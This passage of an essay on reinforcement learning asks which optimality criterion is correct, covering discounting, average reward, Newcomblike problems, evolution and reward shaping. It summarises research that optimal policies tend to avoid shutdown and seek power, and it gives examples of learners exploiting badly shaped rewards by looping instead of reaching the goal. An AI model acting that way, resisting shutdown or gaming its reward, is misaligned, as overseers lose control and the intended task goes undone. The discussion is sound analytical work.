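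The long-run weights also change with the policy, which makes them less neutral than they look. Naik and colleagues describe a process in which going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 on the fifth step. Suppose that both routes return to the choice after five steps. With γ = 0.8, the reward of 2 is discounted to 2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.82, so going left is worth more. Always going left has the higher discounted value from *every* state, including those on the right-hand route. But J is 1 for going left and 2 for going right, because a policy that goes right spends its time in states that lead to a reward of 2. Q-learning with γ = 0.8 compares actions within a state, so it learns to go left and does not maximise J, although Naik and colleagues warn that it is easy to assume otherwise.

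The long-run weights exclude the original choice between Early and Late, because the process never returns to the start state, which therefore has a weight of zero.

### Discounting as a setting of the algorithm

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) continues the dispute over discounting, calling it "a kind of mathematical hack" and giving a case where it makes an agent miss its goal. The agent can stay near its starting point forever at a cost of 1 per step, or walk to the goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Without discounting, walking costs 15 and staying has infinite cost. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking costs 11.43 and staying costs 10, so staying is optimal. Walking is optimal only if γ is above about 0.916.

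This is a serious failure if the designer added γ only to keep the sums finite. But if the machine really has a 10% chance of breaking down after each step, staying put has the lower expected total cost.

*Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the discount factor but treats it as a setting of the algorithm, like α, with average reward as the goal. That goal calls for γ close to 1, where Q-learning tends to perform poorly because each value contains the large constant r̄/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the values of Early and Late are 100.50 and 100.70, and small errors in estimating the constant can hide the difference. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward removes the constant and leaves values of 0.50 and 0.70. In the queuing task, this allowed Q-learning to use discount factors very close to 1 without performing worse.

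The technique weakens a practical reason for using a low γ, but the choice of γ still matters. At γ = 0.5, the centred values are 0.67 for Early and 0.53 for Late, so the program still takes Early.

### Learning while exploring

Two programs with the same rewards and the same γ can also learn different policies because they treat exploration differently. The SARSA algorithm replaces the maximum in the Q-learning update with Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the program takes next. If the program sometimes explores at random, its estimates include the reward it loses by exploring.

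A classic demonstration uses a grid with a cliff along one side. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and stepping off the cliff carries a penalty of 100 and sends the program back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. If the program moves in one of four random directions on 10% of its steps, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of ending in a fall. This adds an expected penalty of 2.5, which is more than the penalty for the step itself. SARSA learns a longer route away from the cliff. Q-learning learns the route along the edge because the maximum in its update rule leaves out future random steps, and it collects less reward per trip than SARSA while it continues to explore.

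If exploration gradually stops, both programs end up taking the route along the edge. Which route is better for a program in use depends partly on whether it will keep making random moves. The designer also decides this, and the decision cannot be inferred from the layout of the grid.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Exploration assumes that the learner can recover from the actions it tries. Naik's convergence theorem for Differential Q-learning requires that the agent can get from any state to any other and that it updates every state-action pair infinitely often. Naik also gives the example of a Mars rover that damages a sensor on a rock and has to work with the damaged sensor from then on. The rover cannot return to its earlier state to learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

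*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) calls environments non-recoverable if one wrong action can permanently reduce the value an agent can still obtain. For example, an agent might face two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 per step forever and the other to no reward, with no way back from either. Always taking the left door fails in the world where the right door is the good one, and choosing at random fails half the time in either world. No learning method can guarantee the best long-run average reward in both worlds, even though each is a simple MDP with an obvious optimal policy.

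*Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies a condition, value-stability, under which one policy can eventually do as well as possible across a class of unknown environments. Roughly, the agent must be able to recover from its past actions without a lasting loss of average reward. The two-door example does not meet this condition.

Whether the agent has learned successfully also depends on the standard. Behind the wrong door it earns nothing, and no other agent in its position could earn more. It has therefore succeeded if we ask only whether it eventually acts as well as its current situation allows, but it has failed completely if we compare it with an agent that chose the other door.

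The agent cannot safely find out which actions are traps, so it has to start with some assumption about them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem with two options. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the second does so with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the first option occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The agent can still switch options afterward, so it is not trapped, but one such loss outweighs many ordinary rewards.

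One experiment compares Bayesian agents, which start with a probability that the world is risky and maximise expected reward, with an infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected reward. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability both had a catastrophe rate of 4%. A Bayesian agent that started with a probability of 1% had a rate of 65%.

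When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6 compared with someone who knew the true world. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability had a median shortfall of 0.4. The designer therefore has to choose between relying on a probability that may be badly wrong and accepting a larger shortfall for protection that may be unnecessary. An agent could learn which choice is better from experience only if it could survive enough of the losses.

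### Environments that respond to the policy

In an ordinary MDP, the environment responds to the agent's actions. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies *Newcomblike decision processes*, in which rewards and transitions may also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, other drivers who know that a type of self-driving car is timid may cut it off more often, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

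The name comes from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that contains a small prize. A predictor has already put a large prize in the opaque box if it expected the agent to leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the large prize is 10, the small one is 5, and the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the policy takes one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are

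$$\text{one box: }10p,\qquad \text{both boxes: }5+10p,\qquad \text{whole policy: }5+5p.$$

Under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one box. But the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10 per round, while always taking both earns 5.

Suppose a Q-learning program explores on 10% of its choices. If it currently prefers one box, p is 0.9, one box pays 9, and both boxes pay 14. Accurate estimates would make it switch to preferring both. If it prefers both boxes, p is 0.1, the payments are 1 and 6, and accurate estimates confirm the preference. The program can therefore maintain only its preference for both boxes, which earns an average of 5.5 per round, compared with 9.5 when it prefers one box.

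Bell and colleagues prove this in general for learners that estimate the values of actions. Suppose such a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, and it eventually almost always picks the action with the highest estimate. If its policy converges, that policy must be ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting, as the absent-minded driver's best plan is. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is to always take one box. The learner cannot converge to this policy because it is not ratifiable: taking both boxes pays more under it.

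The learner may never settle on one action, so the theorem does not imply that it will settle on both boxes. When a learner that has been taking one box switches to both, its payments soon fall from about 14 to about 6. Its estimate for both boxes can then drop below its old estimate for one box, which it has not yet updated even though one box now pays less as well. It switches back, and can spend most of its time taking one box without ever converging. Another of Bell and colleagues' theorems, about how often a learner takes each action, is consistent with this behavior.

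A program that stops exploring early may never discover that taking both boxes pays more, and can keep taking one box for 10 per round. Bell and colleagues show that a learner that doesn't explore forever need only satisfy a weaker condition, that all the actions it *does* take have equal value. Any policy that never randomises meets that condition.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death, who reads its policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is also optimal. A program that chooses the city with the higher estimated reward 90% of the time cannot adopt this policy. It earns an average of 1.8 per round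 whichever city has the higher estimate, and the estimates keep changing order because Death usually goes to the city the program chooses most often.

A *softmax* learner, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher estimated values, can settle on a mixture. Bell and colleagues tested this in a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability p, its expected reward is 20p − 15p², which is five times the absent-minded driver's formula, so the best p is again 2/3. The softmax learner reliably found this mixture if its randomness faded slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also construct a three-action problem where the only ratifiable policy mixes the actions equally, and the learner moves away from that policy whenever it gets close.

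Other problems have several ratifiable policies. For example, an agent whose partner draws its action from the same policy can face the same payoffs as the forgetful person who chooses left or right twice. A learner's starting values and early exploration can then determine whether it ends up with a payoff of 2 or 1 per round.

### Values for actions or for policies

Small changes in what the predictor observes can reverse the result. Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's actual action with 90% accuracy instead of reading its policy. Taking one box then yields an average reward of 9, and taking both yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary MDP, in which Q-learning easily learns to take one box.

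The source of the reward can also matter. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, who bases the score on the expected utility of the agent's action. The overseer also needs a decision theory to calculate this, and Oesterheld shows that in some situations the agent's behaviour follows the overseer's theory rather than its own. Suppose the overseer reasons that the boxes are already full or empty, and therefore always scores taking both boxes 5 higher than taking one. A program that learns from these scores will take both, even in the version where it would have learned to take one if the money itself had been its reward.

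A designer can also have the program learn values for whole policies. If it tries "always one box" for many rounds and then "always both boxes" for many rounds, it will record average rewards of 10 and 5 and choose the first, even when the predictor reads its policy. The Q-learning program that cannot settle on one box has the same environment and rewards, and differs only in learning values for actions instead of policies.

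Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian agent also evaluates whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 1. A predictor with accuracy a fills the opaque box with probability (2a − 1)p + 1 − a, where p is again the probability of taking one box. Raising p from 0 to 1 gains 10(2a − 1) on average from the opaque box and loses the 1 in the transparent box. The agent takes one box when a is above 0.55, which is optimal. However, Aryal and colleagues give it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it calculates this answer rather than learning it from experience.

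## From what a learner does to what is correct

Suppose that, unlike the programs in the orchard problem, all learners settled on the same policy in a given environment. Someone could then argue as follows:

1. In a given environment, learning settles on a particular policy.
2. That policy is optimal under a particular criterion.
3. The criterion under which the learned policy is optimal is the correct one.
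4. Therefore, the environment determines the correct criterion.

Premises 1 and 2 only describe behaviour. The word "correct" first appears in premise 3, so that premise needs a separate defence. A defender could appeal to the learner's success, to natural selection, or to what behaviour reveals about an agent's aims. A more radical defender could claim that correctness is nothing more than what agents do.

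### Success

We need a measure of performance to treat the learner that does best as the correct one. Learning itself also requires such a measure. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, distinguishes learning from other kinds of change by its tendency to improve performance, as measured by an objective. Wear and tear also changes how a robot moves, but it isn't learning because it doesn't improve the robot's performance.

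Suppose the two Q-learning programs compete on the orchards, with a payment of 1.2 for Late. The program with γ = 0.5 takes Early and leads after every odd year, while the one with γ = 0.9 takes Late and leads after every even year. Each program also wins if the judges score with its discount factor. The judges therefore have to choose a horizon or a discount factor before they can name a winner, even though they were supposed to use the contest to make that choice.

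In some problems, one option is clearly better. For example, if the payment is above 2, Late is better than Early at every horizon and every discount factor, so a program that still takes Early has made a mistake. But the overtaking criterion already gives this answer without running a learner.

A learner that never stops learning is even harder to judge. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge researchers to study learning as continual adaptation, not only as a search for a solution after which learning can stop. They leave open how to evaluate such a learner when there is no optimal solution to compare it with.

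### Natural selection

Evolution looks like a learner without a designer, since nobody chose its discount factor or its attitude to risk. Robson (1996) worked out which attitudes to risk evolution would favour in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*.

Take the coin toss that multiplies wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and let it determine an animal's expected number of offspring instead. Each animal reproduces alone and lives for one generation, and its offspring behave as it did. A cautious type avoids the gamble and always has one offspring. The gamblers' fate depends on whether each animal has its own coin or one coin, such as the weather, decides for all of them:

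| Type | Typical growth per generation | Typical numbers after 100 generations, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Gamblers, each with its own coin | +5% | 131 |
| Gamblers, one shared coin | −5% | 0.005 |
| Cautious | 0% | 1 |

If each animal flips its own coin, about half of a large population is lucky in every generation, so the population grows at the mean rate. If one flip decides the outcome for all of them, the population shrinks for the same reason a lone player's wealth does. The gamblers take over in the first case and nearly disappear in the second, although each animal has the same even chance of 1.5 or 0.6 in both.

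Selection therefore favours animals that are more averse to shared risk than to independent risk. Robson shows that this attitude violates expected utility theory and can even lead an animal to choose a gamble that offers it less at every level of luck. For example, an even chance of 1.45 or 0.55 is worse for an individual than an even chance of 1.5 or 0.6. But suppose each animal that takes the worse gamble flips its own coin, while a single coin decides the outcome for all the animals that take the better one. The animals that take the worse gamble then maintain their numbers, because its mean is exactly 1, while the others dwindle.

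Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, describe a starker conflict between individual and population. In 60% of generations, action *a* brings every animal that takes it three offspring and action *b* brings none. In the other 40%, the results are reversed. An animal that always takes *a* has 1.8 offspring on average. But if all of them do so, the population dies out in the first bad generation. If each animal takes *a* with probability f, a large population typically multiplies in each generation by

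$$3\,f^{0.6}(1-f)^{0.4},$$

which is highest at f = 0.6, where it is about 1.53. Selection therefore favours animals that match their choices to the odds, although each has only 1.56 offspring on average. If conditions varied independently from one animal to the next, always taking *a* would win.

These predictions depend on how populations reproduce. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, discuss a model by Robatto and Szentes in which births and deaths occur continuously and do not depend on age. In this model, a population that spends half its time growing at a rate of 50% a year and half shrinking at a rate of 40% does as well as one that grows steadily at 5%. Selection is therefore indifferent to this kind of shared risk, but generally not when fertility or mortality depends on age. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* also separates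 changes in birth and death rates from natural disasters that suddenly cut the population, and finds that each adds its own term to the utility function that selection favours.

Robson and Robalino report some experimental evidence that people dislike shared risk. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, up to 50, before a laser fired at a random height. They earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit. Participants playing alone stacked 19.5 boxes on average, whereas someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Participants stacked slightly fewer when one laser determined the payoffs of 31 people, even if their choices affected nobody else's payoff.

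This may explain our attitudes to risk, but it would justify them only for someone who already wants what selection favours. Even a person who cares only about descendants has to choose between goals. In Brennan and Lo's example, always taking *a* gives her the most children on average, while matching the odds gives her lineage the best chance of lasting. Brennan and Lo describe the behaviour that selection favours as potentially suboptimal for the individual.

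The same gap appears with discounting. In one model that Robson and Robalino describe, selection favours a discount rate equal to the rate at which the population would grow if nobody died early. Using birth rates among the Ache, a hunter-gatherer people of Paraguay, they put this rate at about 5.5% a year. Ordinary mortality of about 2% a year would not have held such a population steady, but it could have done so combined with a yearly 1% chance of a catastrophe that only 3% of people survive.

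That figure is close to the 5% rate at which Ana discounts the whisky's value. If the model is right, it may help explain why she discounts at all, but it gives Ben no reason to wait until year 20. Robson and Robalino point out that a rate of about 5% is also consistent with the moderate values Nordhaus used for climate policy. Stern's case for a rate near zero is a philosophical argument about how the public *ought* to treat the future, and an estimate of the rate evolution produced does not answer it.

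The best case for deferring to evolution is that inherited tastes carry information. Suppose food A gives an animal two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while food B reverses these odds. An animal that tries each food once and picks the one that did better, tossing a coin if they tie, chooses B a third of the time. An animal born with a taste for A never chooses B, because its taste reflects the experience of many ancestors. For the same reason, someone who wants to stay healthy has good reason to trust a taste for a varied diet, but this argument uses the taste only as evidence about how to reach an aim that must be chosen on other grounds.

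### What behaviour reveals

The correct criterion may be the one a learner already uses, and its behaviour may show which one that is. Inferring the criterion is difficult because behaviour depends on both the learner's aim and how it pursues that aim. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the way of pursuing an aim a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse.

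Suppose we see a grower take Late at a payment of 1.2. Each of these descriptions fits her choice:

| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Income | Makes the discounted sum as large as possible, with γ = 0.9 |
| Minus income | Makes the discounted sum as small as possible, with γ = 0.9 |
| Income | Makes the discounted sum as small as possible, with γ = 0.5 |
| Zero, whatever happens | Takes Late regardless of reward |
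| 1 for taking Late, 0 for taking Early | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

In the first row she wants money and is good at getting it, while in the second she hates money and is very bad at avoiding it. Even if we know that she wants money, her choice does not reveal her discount factor, because she may, as in the third row, discount at 0.5 and always do the opposite of what she should.

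Watching her in other situations does not separate the first two rows. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward R as p would treat −R. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R),$$

so the two descriptions predict the same behaviour everywhere. In fact, *any* reward function fits any policy if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to dismiss the second row, even though it seems far-fetched. Mindermann and Armstrong test this idea by measuring a description's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning the first row into the second takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are almost equally simple.

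The descriptions in the last two rows are a bigger problem. Each needs only a record of what she does and a few extra instructions. Every description that fits has to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these two. A realistic description would probably be longer, because it has to specify how and when people go wrong. For example, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for short descriptions would therefore favour these two, which nobody believes, over a realistic one. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the unrealistic descriptions are simple, given a reasonable programming language, but argue less formally that realistic ones are complex.

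People often agree when they judge each other's aims. Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this that we share *normative assumptions*, such as a view of what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which we cannot have learned from observation alone. They connect their result with David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

We can sometimes look inside the agent instead. A Q-learning program's discount factor is in its code, so nobody has to infer it, but a programmer put it there. For humans, Robson and Robalino argue that utility is measurable brain activity that drives choices. If so, brain recordings might help rule out some rows in the table, provided we know which activity represents wanting something and which represents dreading it. Even with a perfect answer, we would only know which criterion the grower uses. We already know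 the rates at which Ana and Ben discount, but not whether either of them is wrong.

### No further question

A more radical reply is that there is nothing left to know once we have described what Ana and Ben do, what they would do in other circumstances, how they would respond to new information, and how well each of them achieves what they want. On this view, asking whose discount rate is *really* correct adds nothing, because no observation could bear on the answer. Many economists already treat utility this way. In the theory of revealed preference, a utility function is only a convenient summary of someone's choices, so there is no separate fact about utility that the choices could fail to match.

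This is a serious position, and no theorem about MDPs refutes it, though it has a drawback. It also explains why the other defences of premise 3 failed, since they required something that does not exist.

If correctness is just what agents do, we lose the ordinary idea of a mistake. A program that never explores may miss Late even when Late pays 1,000, and we want to call that a mistake. But if we credit the program with a reward for whatever it does, as in the last row of the table, neither it nor any other agent has made one.

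A defender can reply that a mistake is a departure from what the agent would do with more experience or better information. That definition covers the program that never tried Late, but it doesn't help with the two Q-learning programs, which have practised as much as they need and still disagree. If we want to use one to correct the other, someone has to decide which counts as better informed, even though both know the same facts.

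The view is also inconsistent with the conclusion it was meant to support, because if no criterion is correct, the environment does not determine the correct one. We could make the conclusion follow from the first two premises by defining "correct" as "whatever learning settles on". But a grower who asks which orchard she should take would then get only a forecast of her own behaviour, and she would still have to choose.

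### Standards inside the agent

Two recent proposals tie the standard to the agent itself or to its aim, which avoids both a universal standard and the claim that any standard is acceptable. Gershman describes an agent that selects its own reward function by picking a goal state, and it receives a reward of 1 for being there. The agent picks the goal using a higher-level rule, which he calls a *subjective function*, that depends on the agent's own state as well as the environment.

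His main example is expected prediction error. For a goal g, let V<sub>g</sub> be the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it pursues g, and let V̂<sub>g</sub> be its current estimate of that amount. The agent prefers goals for which

$$U_g=V_g-\hat V_g$$

is large. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the task ends when the agent reaches its goal. A familiar goal one step away is worth 0.9, and the agent knows it, so U is 0. A new goal two steps away is worth 0.81, but the agent has estimated only 0.3, so U is 0.51 and it picks the new goal. Once it has learned the route, its estimate rises to 0.81, U falls to 0, and it moves on to something else. An agent that maximised ordinary value would keep returning to the nearest goal it could reach.

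This agent chooses its own goals, using a rule supplied from outside. Gershman acknowledges that any subjective function is as "good" as any other in a narrow technical sense, and adds five criteria for preferring some to others. For example, the agent should cover a broad range of goals, and it should not be able to deceive itself into finding every state rewarding. These criteria are sensible for a designer who wants general intelligence, but Gershman also notes that agents with one or a few goals might do perfectly well in their niches, so the demand for breadth reflects the designer's preference. The formula also still contains γ.

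*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) starts from the philosophical study of what standards such as morality and self-interest have in common. On its account, a policy is "fitting", or justified, relative to a reward function and the aim of maximising it, and self-interest and morality need separate reward functions. Suppose the sprays used at Early would pollute a village well. For a grower with γ = 0.5, Early is fitting relative to her income, but Late may be fitting relative to a reward function that counts the harm to the villagers. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a further standpoint that takes both self-interest and morality into account.

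On this analysis, a claim of correctness is relative to a reward function, and an agent can make mistakes because it can fail to maximise its reward. Such a claim still falls well short of a full justification. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss a toy problem called Cake or Death, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing earns 3 if killing is ethical, and the agent can ask which is ethical before it acts. The best policy is to ask and then follow the answer. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that, relative to this reward function, killing the three people is morally right if the answer is that killing is ethical. Most of us would conclude that something is wrong with the reward function, and we could not reach that conclusion by checking how well the policy maximises it.

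"Maximise the reward" is also incomplete as an aim until someone has chosen how to add up rewards over time.

### What most goals have in common

Even if the environment does not select a goal, it might favour some behaviour under most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues prove results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They take an MDP without rewards and ask which actions would be optimal as the reward function varies.

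Suppose an agent can go left to state A, where it stays forever, or right to a junction J. From J it moves to either B or C and stays there forever. Four different rewards can be assigned to A, J, B and C in 24 ways. Turner and colleagues call this set of arrangements an *orbit*. Under average reward, only the final state matters. A has a higher reward than both B and C in 8 of the 24 arrangements, so going left is optimal in those 8 and going right is optimal in the other 16. These counts are the same for any four different rewards.

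Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the best reward per step that the agent could obtain from that state, averaged over many reward functions. If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, A has a power of 1/2 and J has a power of 2/3, because the better of two such rewards averages 2/3. Going right therefore keeps more options open and leads to more power. If A represents being shut down, most arrangements of the rewards make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They show that the same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where dying leads to a single final screen and staying alive leaves many possibilities open.

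These results assume a criterion to define "optimal", so they do not derive one from the environment. If γ is close enough to 0, the agent compares only the rewards at A and J, and going left is optimal in 12 of the 24 arrangements instead of 8.

They also need a way to count goals. "Most" here means that every arrangement has equal weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify good rewards. The count also depends on the number of states. If the model included five different shutdown states, all reachable only by going left, the best final state would be on the left in five cases out of seven. For a particular program, the encoding of its observations determines the number of states, so that number need not be arbitrary, but the encoding doesn't determine how much weight each goal should get.

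Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring what agents will pursue from what would help them achieve their goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. One can reply that a reward function may include all of these concerns, so that an optimal policy already takes them into account. But then the prediction depends on how common such reward functions are among real agents, which we cannot learn by counting rearrangements. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends the idea that power is useful for many goals, but finds that in many situations no suitable notion of power ranks the agent's options, so the idea does not help predict what the agent will do.

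The results can still guide a choice when there is a distribution over goals. Suppose someone has to go left or right before finding out what she will want, and thinks the rewards at A, B and C are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If she wants the highest expected average reward, she should go right, for an expected 2/3 per step instead of 1/2. But someone who already knows she wants A most should go left, and the fact that going right is better for most other goals is no reason against it.

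## What has to be added to the structure

A person's knowledge that she wants state A most is an input missing from the transition probabilities. For processes in general, this input has seven parts. In each row of the table, two people face the same process and agree on all but one of the parts.

| What someone has to specify | One person | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as reward, and how much | Values the cider offered with Late at 1.2 and takes Late | Values the same cider at 0.8 and takes Early |
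| How delay matters | Discounts at γ = 0.9 and takes Late at a payment of 1.2 | Discounts at γ = 0.5 and takes Early |
| How risk matters | Prefers an even chance of 1 or 4 crates to a certain 2 | Prefers the certain 2 |
| Whether finite losses matter in an endless process | Is indifferent between the orchards even if Late costs 1,000 | Takes Early |
| How to combine rewards that go to different people | Gives two successive tenants 5 and 0 | Gives them 2 and 2 |
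| From which standpoint to judge a policy | Buys a gym membership and exercises | Goes home without buying |
| Whether to rank every pair of options | Leaves the orchards unranked at a payment of 1.2 | Takes Late |

Specifying the reward includes setting the exchange rates between goods. The growers who disagree about the cider both discount at γ = 0.9, so each takes Late if she values the cider at more than about 1.05.

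The example about risk comes from Jonsson. He notes that his first axiom, applied to expected rewards, commits a person to the gamble because it averages 2.5 crates. Someone whose utility for x crates is −1/x prefers the certain 2 crates, because their utility is −0.5 and the gamble's expected utility is −0.625.

The two people who divide crops between tenants both ignore delay and agree on how well off each tenant would be, but one maximises the sum and the other maximises the smaller share. Either might accept 5 one year and 0 the next for herself, so her attitude to her own good and bad years does not determine how she should treat two tenants.

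The gym example comes from *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step later has a reward of 30. A reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), which is called hyperbolic discounting. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. If she judges the plan from the start, she should carry it out. If she judges each step when it comes and foresees that she will give up, she should not join. As with the driver who forgets, a full description of the process does not determine which standpoint to use. Skalse and Abate note that discounting at a constant rate is the only kind that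 never produces such reversals.

Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who cannot compare justice and mercy. A small bonus can distinguish the two cases. A grower who is indifferent at a payment of 1 takes Late when the payment rises to 1.1. A grower who follows the overtaking criterion cannot rank the orchards at 1.2 and still cannot at 1.3.

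One choice can settle several parts of what has to be added. If rewards are bounded, a person who adopts a constant discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1 has also decided that finite losses matter and has ranked every pair of reward streams. Her plans will still look best to her later, as long as she remembers where she is. She still has to decide what counts as reward, how risk matters and how to treat other people.

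### Asking for a price

A single question can supply the missing discount factor. Jonsson asks which payment c would make a person indifferent between having a stream now and having it a year later. For the orchards, a grower with a constant discount factor is indifferent when c = 2/(1 + γ), so

$$\gamma=\frac{2}{c}-1 .$$

If she answers 1.25, her γ is 0.6. That number is enough to rank the policies in any other finite process, as long as she has put its rewards on the same scale and wants the largest expected discounted sum. Other answers point to other criteria:

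| Her answer | What it fits |
|---|---|
| 1.25 | Constant discounting with γ = 0.6 |
| 1 | No discounting, with compensation for delay |
| Indifferent at every payment | Average reward |
| Unable to say at any payment strictly between 0 and 2 | Overtaking |
| 0.8 | None of these |

An answer of 0.8 would make γ equal to 1.5, so a crop in ten years would count for about 58 times as much as one today, and the endless sum would be infinite. Nor does 0.8 fit compensation for delay, which requires a price of 1. At least one assumption about her must therefore be wrong. Perhaps the payment is worth more to her than its stated amount, so that a stated 0.8 is worth 1 to her. Or she may expect to lose the orchard at some point, with a 60% chance of losing it after an even number of years. Early's expected lead is then 2 × 0.4 − c, which is zero when c is 0.8.

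Any answer above 1 and up to 2 fits some constant γ, so testing whether her discount rate is constant requires a second question. Suppose the same two orchards will become available a year from now, and she has to commit today. What payment c′, received next year, would make her indifferent? If γ is constant, c′ equals her first answer. With the weights from the gym example, the first answer is about 1.39 and c′ is about 1.23. At a payment of 1.3, this grower would commit to Late a year ahead, but would take Early if she could choose again when the year came.

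The two prices together reveal how much weight she gives to next year's rewards relative to this year's. Taking Early gains her a crop of 2 now, but from next year she is a year behind where Late would have put her. She has priced that delay at c′, payable next year. If w is next year's relative weight, then

$$c=2-w\,c',\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{2-c}{c'} .$$

Answers of 1.25 and 1.25 give w = 0.6, while 1.39 and 1.23 give about 0.5. The formula assumes that she adds up weighted rewards, but not that the weights shrink at a constant rate. Two equal answers support a constant rate but don't prove it, because the rate might change further ahead. Asking about a start in two years, three years and so on would test that.

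### Changes to the rewards that make no difference

Many tables of rewards express the same preferences, so the person does not need to find a single correct one. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identifies two changes that leave the optimal policies the same. The first multiplies every reward by the same positive number. The second, potential-based shaping, adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to each reward, as in the earlier table of shaped orchard rewards. Unless we know more about the process, any other change may make a different policy optimal.

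*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows which conditions make shaping harmless. If G is the discounted sum of the original rewards over T steps, the shaped sum is

$$G'=G+\gamma^{T}\varphi(s_T)-\varphi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every policy, and the middle term vanishes as T grows if γ is below 1 and φ is bounded.

The middle term does not always vanish under other criteria. Suppose γ = 1 in the orchard problem, and φ is 1 in the crop-year state and 0 elsewhere. An accountant might do this by recording half of each crop in the year when the trees are preparing to bear it. With a payment of 1.2, Early's rewards become 2, 1, 1, 1, … and Late's become 2.2, 1, 1, 1, …. Late's total is now 0.2 higher at every horizon, so Late is optimal under overtaking, which gave no optimal policy before. Late is also now better over nine years, where Early's total was previously higher, at 10 to 9.2. Both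 long-run averages are still 1.

| Change to the rewards | Discounted sum, endless process | Average reward | Overtaking | Expected total, process certain to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double every reward | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add 1 at every step | No effect | No effect | No effect | Can change the best policy |
| Potential-based shaping | No effect if it uses the same γ | No effect if it uses γ = 1 | Can change the best policy | No effect if it uses γ = 1 and φ is 0 at the end |

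Adding 1 to the reward at every step can change which policy is best in a process that ends, because policies that last longer collect more of the added reward. Doubling the rewards can also change the choice of someone who is averse to risk. The gambler with exponential utility and λ = −0.01 preferred an even chance of $100 to a certain $36. If both amounts double, the gamble is worth about $57 to her, so she takes the certain $72.

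Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, and a bonus that is not potential-based can defeat its purpose. In an example from Klassen's lecture slides on the theorem (2016), a program loses 1 for every step and earns 100 for reaching a goal. A designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so moving back and forth forever earns more than arriving. Subtracting 3 for each step back would turn the bonus into a difference in potential. Klassen quotes a 1998 experiment in which the same problem occurred. A program learning to ride a bicycle rode in circles around its starting point, because it gained reward for approaching the goal and lost none for moving away.

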